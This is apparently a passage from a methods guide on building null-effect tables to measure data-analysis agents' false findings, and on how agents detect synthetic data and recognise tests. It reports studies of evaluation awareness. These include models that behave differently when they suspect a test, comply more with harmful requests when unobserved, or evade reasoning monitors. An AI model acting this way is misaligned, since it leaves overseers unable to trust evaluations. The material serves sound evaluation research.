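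A neutral label such as "exposure X" would hide this problem. The agents already believed that alcohol was likely to cause this cancer, and that belief may also shape the answer a user gets when asking about alcohol. Testing only with the neutral label removes one cause of the false positives that the test is supposed to count. But with a real label, an agent can recall a famous dataset, which spoils the test. When *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* replaced gene names with codes, agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Their accuracy without any data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with the original data barely changed. The codes therefore made the test a better measure of whether agents could read the data, but a worse one of how they would behave with real gene names.

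The more meaning a builder removes, the less the task resembles ordinary work. Few doctors would send an agent a table with columns X1 to X8 and ask whether X3 affects X7. An agent may treat such a table as a statistics exercise, and the generic column names alone may make it suspect a test. Starting with obscure or private data is usually better, keeping the column names and replacing only the details that identify people and places.

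A builder can also vary the treatment's label instead of hiding it. The same null table could label the treatment as a blood-pressure drug in some sessions and as reading glasses in others. Both labels are plausible because both treatments go mostly to older patients. If the agent reports an effect on blood pressure more often for the drug than for the glasses, the difference shows how much its expectations contribute to its false positives.

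## Can an agent see that a table is synthetic?

Disguising a famous dataset can stop a model from recognising it, but the table may still look artificial. How easily an agent notices this depends on what it can compare the table with. A classifier trained on labelled real and synthetic rows can learn how the two differ. A data-analysis agent usually gets one table and never sees the hospital's original records, so it has to rely on its general knowledge of hospital records.

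### With real rows for comparison

The classifier two-sample test measures how well a classifier can separate two sets of rows. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe it in five steps. With 1,000 real patients and 1,000 simulated ones, a builder could carry them out as follows:

1. Label the real patients 0 and the simulated ones 1.
2. Mix the rows and set 600 of them aside at random.
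3. Train a classifier on the other 1,400.
4. Have it label the 600 rows, and calculate the share it gets right.
5. Compare that share with 50%, the expected result if both sets come from the same distribution.

In that case, the accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/600), or about 2 percentage points. An accuracy of 54% would have a p-value of about 0.025. This is good evidence that the two sets differ, but the difference is small, since the classifier still mislabels 46% of the rows.

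Many researchers report AUROC instead, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. *TabSCM* (2026) uses a reversed scale, 1 − (2 × AUROC − 1), where 1 means that the classifier can't separate real rows from synthetic ones. An AUROC of 0.82 becomes 0.36 on that scale, so a builder should check which scale a paper uses.

*Tabular Data Generation Models* (2024) applied the test to carefully tuned generators. The median AUROC was about 0.65 for the diffusion models TabSyn and TabDDPM and about 0.82 for the older CTGAN and TVAE. *XGenBoost* (Achterberg, Haas and colleagues, 2026) compared seven generators on 11 mostly large datasets and ranked them from hardest to detect (1) to easiest (7). The paper's own tree-based generator averaged 1.8, TabSyn averaged 2.4, and CTGAN and TVAE each averaged about 6.4.

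A score near chance may only mean that the classifier is weak. Kapar and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier on data from six generators. Carefully tuned XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, consistently did best. They also identified which columns reveal that a row is synthetic by shuffling one column at a time and measuring how much worse the classifier became. For TabSyn's version of the Adult census data, these columns included age, weekly working hours and education.

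With a null dataset, the classifier may also detect the builder's deliberate change. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that comparing real pairs of values with shuffled pairs tests whether two columns are related. If the builder has shuffled blood pressure, a good classifier can pick out the altered rows because the readings no longer rise with age. Running the test both with and without the outcome column is therefore useful. A high score only when the outcome is included suggests that the classifier is detecting the relationships the builder changed, while a high score in both runs suggests a flaw in the other columns.

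### One table and no comparison

A classifier trained to spot synthetic rows in some tables may not spot them in others. In *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on 14 public tables and synthetic versions of each, then tested the detectors either on new rows from the same tables or on tables not used in training.

| Source of the synthetic rows | Tables in the test | Best detector's AUROC |
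|---|---|---|
| TVAE | Familiar | 0.92 |
| TabSyn | Familiar | 0.87 |
| CTGAN | Familiar | 0.86 |
| TabDDPM | Familiar | 0.86 |
| All four | Familiar | 0.77 |
| All four | Unseen | 0.60 |

On unseen tables, the AUROCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.60, and the best detectors labelled only 52% of rows correctly. The same group built a better detector in *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability* (2025). It reads each column's name and value separately, and its training discourages it from relying on features that identify a particular table. It reached an AUROC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 66% on unseen tables. But when they trained it on tables from one subject area, such as finance, and tested it on another, such as science, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55.

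These results are only partly reassuring for a builder, because the detectors judged one row at a time. An agent can examine a whole table and notice that no values are missing or that two columns are uncorrelated. Its language model can also interpret the columns using background knowledge, such as the fact that husbands are usually male, which a small detector has to learn from examples.

### Language models as detectors

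*LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) tested whether language models can tell real tables from synthetic ones. In each trial, a model saw 20 random rows with their column names and the size of the full dataset, and had to answer "real" or "synthetic". A second version of the task added summary statistics for the full dataset, including averages, category frequencies and correlations. The researchers used two American census datasets. Adult has readable categories such as "Craft-repair", while the other, from 2018, has numeric codes. They made synthetic versions with CTGAN, TVAE and a Gaussian copula at default settings.

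The table below gives each model's accuracy on real or synthetic samples, whichever is lower. On this measure, guessing scores about 50%, and always giving the same answer scores 0%.

| Dataset | Generator | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rows only | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with statistics | Llama 3.1 8B, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | CTGAN | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adult | TVAE | 100% | 100% | 0% |
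| 2018 census | CTGAN | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2018 census | TVAE | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| 2018 census | Gaussian copula | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Llama called nearly every Adult sample real and every 2018 sample synthetic. It treated features such as a few very high incomes as signs of fabrication, although the real census data had them too. Gemini made no mistakes when it saw only rows. When it also saw summary statistics, it called every CTGAN sample from the 2018 census real, perhaps because the statistics looked realistic.

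Two people also judged samples in 120 trials each. Their combined score on the same measure was 66%, and they noticed many of the same contradictions as Gemini, such as mismatches between sex and family role.

The Adult dataset records education twice, in words and as a number, and CTGAN and TVAE sometimes made the two disagree. This mismatch was Gemini's main clue. In one sample, it flagged that tenth grade had the code 4, "not 6". It may have relied partly on memorized data, since 6 is the code in the real Adult dataset. With an unfamiliar hospital's codes, a model could detect only that the same category had two different numbers.

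A logistic regression that trained on real and CTGAN rows from Adult labelled only 54% of new rows correctly, yet Gemini identified every CTGAN sample. One likely reason is that an ordinary logistic regression adds up the evidence from each column separately, so it easily misses contradictions between columns. Another is that Gemini saw 20 rows at once. CTGAN listed "never-married" people as husbands in 4.5% of its rows. The chance that a sample of 20 contains at least one is

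1 − 0.955²⁰ = 0.60,

and a table of 1,000 rows should contain about 45. A flaw that hardly affects a row-by-row score can therefore be obvious in a whole table.

The study is too small to show how reliable Gemini is. Of the 3,600 calls planned for Adult, 3,263 failed, mostly because of usage limits, and each Gemini result in the table comes from only 8 to 12 trials. If a model correctly identifies all five of five synthetic samples, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 57% to 100%. Slokom and colleagues did not test diffusion models, whose output is harder to detect. Newer models have replaced both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The models also could not run code and were asked directly whether the data were real, whereas an agent studying a drug may never consider the question.

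### A fabricated eye-surgery trial

A builder might be tempted to have a language model invent a whole table. In 2023, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare used GPT-4 to do this for a trial comparing two kinds of cornea transplant, to show how easily someone could fabricate medical evidence. Wjst examined the data in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* and found seven flaws:

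- No values were missing.
- The records of which patients had both eyes treated made no sense.
- Some patients' names did not match their sex.
- Many patients were exactly 17 years old.
- Surgery dates were unevenly spread over the study period, and some fell on weekends, when hospitals rarely schedule this kind of operation.
- Visual acuity took only five different values.
- Some second and third digits were more common than others.

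A small set of acuity values may be normal, because an eye chart has a limited number of lines. Wjst saw no major flaw in the correlations between columns but wanted a real trial for comparison. The mismatched names are much stronger evidence that the table is synthetic, because they are errors in individual records that anyone can check.

Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, then tried to remove such flaws. They had GPT-4o create 12 datasets for three invented eye studies and ran 304 forensic tests on them. Of these tests, 103 detected signs of fabrication, including 12 each for mismatched names, weekend visits and very weak correlations between study variables. They then wrote detailed instructions to avoid the flaws and created 12 new datasets. This time only 14 of 304 tests detected a problem,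 and four datasets passed as authentic.

### Which methods leave which marks

Most of these marks can also appear in null datasets that start from real records:

| Mark | What can cause it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible rows, such as an untreated patient with a dose | Shuffling columns separately, or a neural generator | Shuffle linked columns together, or calculate one from the other |
| Blood pressure unrelated to age | Shuffling the outcome, or filling columns independently | Build a conditional null |
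| No missing values | A generator that trained only on complete rows | Simulate the gaps as well |
| Too little rounding to fives and tens | Shuffling residuals, or drawing from a smooth curve | Restore the source's rounding |
| Weekend appointments, or ages that contradict birth dates | Generating dates and ages independently | Copy the source's weekday pattern and calculate ages from dates |
| Many patients with identical covariates | Resampling patients with replacement | Use each patient once |
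| Treatment unrelated to age in ordinary hospital records | Assigning treatment by coin toss | Make the odds depend on age |

Rounding is easy to overlook. Suppose nurses often round blood pressure, so that 30% of the hospital's readings end in zero. Shuffling residuals produces readings such as 133.7, and after the builder rounds these to whole numbers, only about 10% will end in zero. In a table of 1,000 patients, that is about 100 readings instead of 300, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

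The builder can repair this by replacing the highest new reading with the highest original reading, the second highest with the second highest, and so on. The table then has exactly the original set of readings. Because the replacement doesn't depend on treatment, it doesn't bring back the drug's effect. For simulators, Achterberg and colleagues draw numbers from the distribution of recorded values, which reproduces most of the original rounding.

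A planted effect can also reveal that a table is synthetic by changing the last digits of its readings. If the builder subtracts 8 mmHg from every treated patient's blood pressure, 140 becomes 132 and 150 becomes 142. Treated patients' readings then cluster on numbers ending in 2, while untreated patients' readings still cluster on numbers ending in 0. Subtracting 10 avoids this. For a smaller effect, the builder can subtract 10 from the readings of a random 40% of treated patients, which lowers the group's average by 4 mmHg without changing any last digits.

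But real readings don't always favour round numbers. *Italian network for obesity and cardiovascular disease surveillance*, a project that collected blood pressure readings from family doctors, treated an even spread of last digits as a sign of correct measurement. The builder should therefore match the distribution of last digits in the source dataset.

An agent that can run code can check for all these marks itself. Wjst used what he called a "quick & dirty" script. Counting last digits, finding the weekday of each visit and searching for contradictory rows take a few lines of code each. But an agent that runs such checks doesn't necessarily suspect a test, because careful analysts also run them on real data. *Endometrial scratching in women undergoing IVF/ICSI* combined the results of several fertility trials after checking their data for missing values, outliers and impossible combinations,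 such as a live birth without a pregnancy.

### A blind test for the builder

Before using a null dataset, the builder can have other language models try to tell it from real data:

1. Split the source dataset in two. Build null tables from one half and take real tables from the other, with the same number of rows and the same file format. Use a source that the models don't remember, or they may recognise the real tables.
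2. Show each model one table per session, in random order, and let it run code. Ask whether the table is real or constructed, how confident it is, and which rows or statistics support its answer.
3. Score real and constructed tables separately, as Slokom and colleagues did, to expose a model that gives the same answer every time.
4. Look for each cited flaw in the real tables too. If it is just as common there, as the high incomes that Llama objected to were, leave it alone.
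5. Repair the other flaws, then repeat the check that the data contain no effect, because a repair can accidentally bring one back.
6. Test newly built tables, and finish with a model that played no part in the earlier rounds.

The last step matters because repairs aimed at particular tests may fix only what those tests measure. Taloni and colleagues wrote their instructions after seeing the forensic results and then repeated the analysis, so the four datasets that passed might still fail a different test.

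The test also needs enough tables to detect a model that does only somewhat better than chance. With 20 real and 20 constructed tables, a model that guesses will get 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the model can tell the two kinds apart to some degree. But a model with a true accuracy of 60% would reach 26 only about a third of the time. With 100 tables of each kind, a test with a similar false-positive rate would detect that accuracy about 86% of the time.

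## What changes when an agent suspects a test?

An agent can suspect a test even when the table looks real. The request may read like an exam question, or the folder may contain only a file called "null_017.csv". *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. An agent can do one of these without the others.

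| What the agent does | Example with the hospital's table | How a builder can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | Asked afterwards, it correctly answers that the request was a test | Show it real sessions and test sessions, and ask which are which |
| Says so unprompted | It writes "this looks like a benchmark" before opening the file | Search its reasoning and its report |
| Acts on it | It corrects for multiple tests only when it suspects a test | Give it the same table with and without signs of a test, and compare the answers |

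Only acting on the suspicion changes the false-positive rate, but the other two are easier to measure.

### Recognising a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute and the research programme LASR Labs, measured how well models recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. Each judge read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the output would probably go to a user or to someone scoring it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

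The judges' AUROC, where 0.5 is random guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did better within each commercial family. From oldest to newest, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. All three companies have since released stronger models.

A small part of this success may come from the mix of transcripts. Agents' working sessions made up 24% of the test transcripts and 44% of the real ones, and the rest were chats. A judge that labeled every chat a test and every working session real, using no other information, would have an AUROC of 0.60.

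Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark of this kind in 2025. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, it had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and the best AUROC among nine models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions. The figure for agent sessions is more relevant to data analysis, where the agent opens files and runs code. The two benchmarks used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

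The newer project also found a bias that affects such comparisons. Six models judged real coding sessions from all six of them, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions as the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none because every session was real. The bias remained when the judges rewrote up to nine of the last messages. To check whether null-data sessions look real, a builder should therefore compare them with real sessions of the same agent.

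These scores are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what happens in practice, because the judges answered a direct question about testing, which an agent analyzing blood pressure data may never consider.

### Saying so unprompted

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six open models represent internally with what they write. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. For every model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of suspicion. The models were hardly more likely to voice suspicion on the prompts that the probe scored as most test-like than on the others.

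The probe may have detected the layout of the prompts rather than awareness of being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such probes respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues took their real prompts from ordinary chats and their test prompts from benchmarks, so layout could explain some of their result.

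Models differ greatly in how often they say they suspect a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its tests and calls it a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's system card (the developer's description of a model's safety tests) for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports still more signs of it. The card also reports that the new model is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so the absence of stated suspicion is weak evidence that such a model doesn't suspect a test.

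A builder who searches data-analysis transcripts for suspicion needs a more precise rule than a search for the word "test", which would flag every t-test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has a language model check separately for the belief that a question comes from a test and the belief that the user is testing the model. Its instructions exclude unrelated senses of "test".

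### More careful, or less

Suspicion can bias a false-positive rate in either direction. An agent that thinks it is being graded may check its assumptions and correct for multiple tests when it would normally do neither, so the measured rate will be too low. But an agent that decides the hospital is invented may also conclude that its report won't lead anyone to take the drug. If it then stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the measured rate will be too high. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes both reactions in safety tests. Some models tried to pass the test, while others complied more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seemed absent.

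An agent may also guess wrongly about what the test rewards. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a safety test but concludes that it should follow the dangerous instructions. A data-analysis agent could similarly recognise a benchmark, assume that every question has a finding to discover, and report one.

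The evidence on how often models act on their suspicions is mixed. OpenAI states that suspicion changed how often o3, its 2025 reasoning model, misbehaved in safety tests. During one part of o3's training, the share of runs in which it wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Even so, its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed high in many of the tests.

By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that voicing suspicion of a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study that compared 25 models' compliance with requests when they had reason to think they were being observed and when they did not. Compliance rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five models. In Kaplan's own experiment,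 harmful training shifted two small models' answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as their answers to the others.

These results can all be true, because the effect of suspecting a test probably depends on the model and the test's apparent purpose. They also come mostly from safety tests, where it is often obvious which answer looks good. An agent analyzing a table of blood pressures may be more cautious if it suspects a test, but it still has to work out whether the drug has an effect, unless it guesses that the table was built with no true effect.

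A builder can measure how suspecting a test changes an agent's behaviour by giving it each null table in two separate sessions, once with a request that resembles ordinary work and once with a request that says the task is part of a benchmark. If the agent reports false effects in 20% of the ordinary sessions and 10% of the benchmark sessions, the announcement halved the rate. If the two rates are equal, knowing about a test may not change the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the ordinary version as a test too.

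### Giveaways in the request and the folder

To study which clues models use to recognize tests, Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models (1 billion to about 14 billion parameters) to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. A larger model sorted the explanations into four kinds: the format of the task, artificial inputs such as invented websites, memory of a known benchmark, and reasoning about why someone would send the prompt. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, format and artificial inputs made up over 90% of the explanations. Near 12 billion parameters, their share fell to about 60%, while memory and reasoning about purpose rose to about 35%.

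Rewriting the prompts to remove typical test phrases changed the answer from "test" to "real use" for an average of 48% of 200 highly test-like prompts. This result doesn't show whether behaviour changed along with the label. The agents people use for data analysis are also far larger than the models studied, and Singh and Chaudhary expect that rewording may work less well on them. If the trend continues, removing a multiple-choice layout won't be enough, and the request will also need a believable purpose.

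Here are two invented requests about the same table:

- "Using data.csv, determine whether treatment has an effect on sbp. End with YES or NO and a confidence from 0 to 100."
- "We're reviewing the new tablets on Thursday. Can you check whether they're bringing pressures down? The export and the codebook are in the clinic folder. Half a page is plenty."

Stating the answer format makes the response easier to score, but it makes the task look like a benchmark. If the format isn't stated, a grader has to extract the conclusion afterwards. Several other details can reveal that the task is a test.

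| Giveaway | Why it looks like a test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A file name such as "null_017.csv" or "task_data.csv" | It names the experiment, not the contents | Use the kind of name that the hospital's own exports have |
| A folder with a single file in it | Real projects accumulate codebooks, notes and old scripts | Add such files, and check that none of them reveals an effect |
| Files that all date from the same second | A script created the folder | Give them plausible dates |
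| A warning not to report false findings | Few users mention this unless they are checking for it | Leave it out, or test it as a separate condition |
| "I'm certain the drug works. Please confirm." | It looks like an attempt to tempt the agent | Use the mild hopes that real users express |
| Great urgency or lives at stake | The drama has no connection with a routine question | Give an ordinary reason for asking |

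Leading questions may make an agent suspect a test, but real users ask them, and their effect on agents is worth measuring. The builder can pair each leading request with a neutral one and check whether the agent voices suspicion more often under the leading version.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often guessed that someone was testing them for fabrication. When the agent is given a table with no true effect, that guess is close to the truth, so it could make the agent more cautious and lower the rate the test measures.

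Giveaways in the table itself, such as too little rounding, need separate fixes, and so does a famous dataset that the agent recognises. Two questions from *EvalDetectBench* are useful for a final check of the whole task. The first is whether a subtly incorrect answer would cause anyone concrete harm, and the second is whether the requester seems to already know what a good response looks like.

### Comparing the test with real use

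Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe a way to check whether a test environment looks real. They started with logs of the UK AI Security Institute's own staff using Claude Code. A hospital that already uses an agent could follow the same steps:

1. Collect logs of real sessions, including what the agent read and did.
2. Have a language model summarise each log as a task.
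3. Give those tasks to the agent in the test environment.
4. Show a model one real log and one test log in random order, and ask which came from the test.

The tasks in both sets are the same, so a model that picks out the test log must be using something in the environment, such as the folder, the tools or the user's replies. In the institute's trial, the best model chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. The real logs all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judge produced its own test logs, so differences in writing style may have affected the scores.

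The builder can then add a third set of logs, from sessions with null tables. If models can't tell the first two sets apart but can pick out the third, the request or the table is making the session look like a test, and the environment is not. Souly and colleagues note that suspicion caused by the task alone may be harmless. If the hospital's staff actually ask such questions, an agent that finds them test-like will be just as suspicious in ordinary use, so the test will still represent its work.

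### Null and planted tables under the same suspicion

Suppose an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 60% of sessions for each kind of table. The rates in the first two columns are invented.

| | No suspicion | Suspicion | Measured, with 60% suspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| Difference | 50 points | 45 points | 47 points |

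The difference between the tables is nearly right, but the false-positive rate is about half what an ordinary user would see. Kaplan similarly argues that if an AI model that grades answers has the same biases before and after a change, they cancel in the comparison. Suspicion's effect cancels exactly only if it lowers both rates by the same number of points. An agent that refused to report anything under suspicion would also show a smaller difference.

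Suspicion distorts results more when it is unequal between datasets with no effect and datasets with a planted one, because an agent that ignores the data can then seem to detect real effects. For example, such an agent might claim an effect 40% of the time when it suspects nothing and 10% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60% of the null datasets but only 20% of the planted ones, it will claim an effect in 22% of the null datasets and 34% of the planted ones.

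Matched pairs prevent most such imbalances, because the two tables share their patients, columns, file names and request, but the result itself can still cause one. An agent that expects a blood-pressure drug to work may become suspicious when it finds no effect, and it will find no effect more often in null tables. The builder should report how often the agent voiced suspicion on each kind of table.

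Comparisons between models can mislead when one model suspects a test more often than the other. Suppose an old agent and a new one both have false-positive rates of 20% without suspicion and 5% with it. If the old one suspects a test in 20% of sessions and the new one in 80%, their measured rates will be 17% and 8%. The new agent will appear to produce about half as many false findings, although a user who raised no suspicion would get the same number from both. Since newer models are better at recognising tests, improvements in null-data scores should be checked for this effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly advises readers to interpret an absence of observed failures in its safety tests alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

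### Mixing null tables with ordinary work

Mixing null tables into genuine requests gives the agent the fewest contextual clues that it is being tested. If one in 20 requests at the hospital contains a null table, and those requests come through the same system in the same style as the rest, the agent has little besides the table and the question to suggest a test. Collecting 200 null results takes 4,000 requests, so this method suits a hospital that already uses an agent heavily.

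Ordinary traffic also provides a baseline for suspicion. OpenAI searched samples of its own traffic for reasoning about grading or oversight, and human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. The search may have missed cases, and the two figures come from different models. Still, if an agent voiced suspicion in 10% of sessions with null tables and almost never in its other work, the null tables would clearly not be passing as ordinary requests.

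Someone has to stop each null report before a doctor acts on it, and the hospital's managers need to know about the test. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the builder must also remove any that mention the null tables, or later sessions will no longer be independent.

### Leaving out the suspecting runs

One way to check whether suspicion explains a result is to discard every run in which the agent voices it and recalculate the rates from the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) did this for its main result, that models' written reasoning differed depending on whether a hint appeared in the user's message or in a tool's output. Models voiced suspicion more often when the hint was in the user's message, so suspicion could have caused the difference. But the difference remained without those runs, and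 it grew in three models, for example from 0.215 to 0.241 in Kimi K2.6. The paper warns that selection effects and mistakes in flagging could still have influenced this comparison.

Selection can cause bias even when suspicion doesn't affect the answers. Suppose an agent analyses 200 null tables and 200 with a planted effect, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 70%. Each time it finds no effect, it has a one-in-three chance of remarking that the exercise may be a test.

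| | All runs | Without suspecting runs |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 20/200 = 10% | 20/140 = 14% |
| Sensitivity | 140/200 = 70% | 140/180 = 78% |

Both rates rise because the agent reported nothing in any of the discarded runs. This makes the agent look more prone to false findings and better at detecting real ones, though its behavior hasn't changed. Discarding runs also misses those in which the agent suspected a test but didn't say so.

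If the agent voices suspicion before it has seen any results, the request, the folder or the look of the table must have prompted it. Because the results didn't prompt the suspicion, leaving out the run can't select for a particular finding by that route, though it may still select on how long the agent thinks or how many files it reads. The builder can report the false-positive rate and the run count for all runs, for runs without any voiced suspicion, and for runs without early suspicion. If the three rates are close, voiced suspicion probably matters little to the result. If they differ widely, the rate for all runs should remain the main figure, because it is the only one that doesn't exclude runs based on what the agent wrote.
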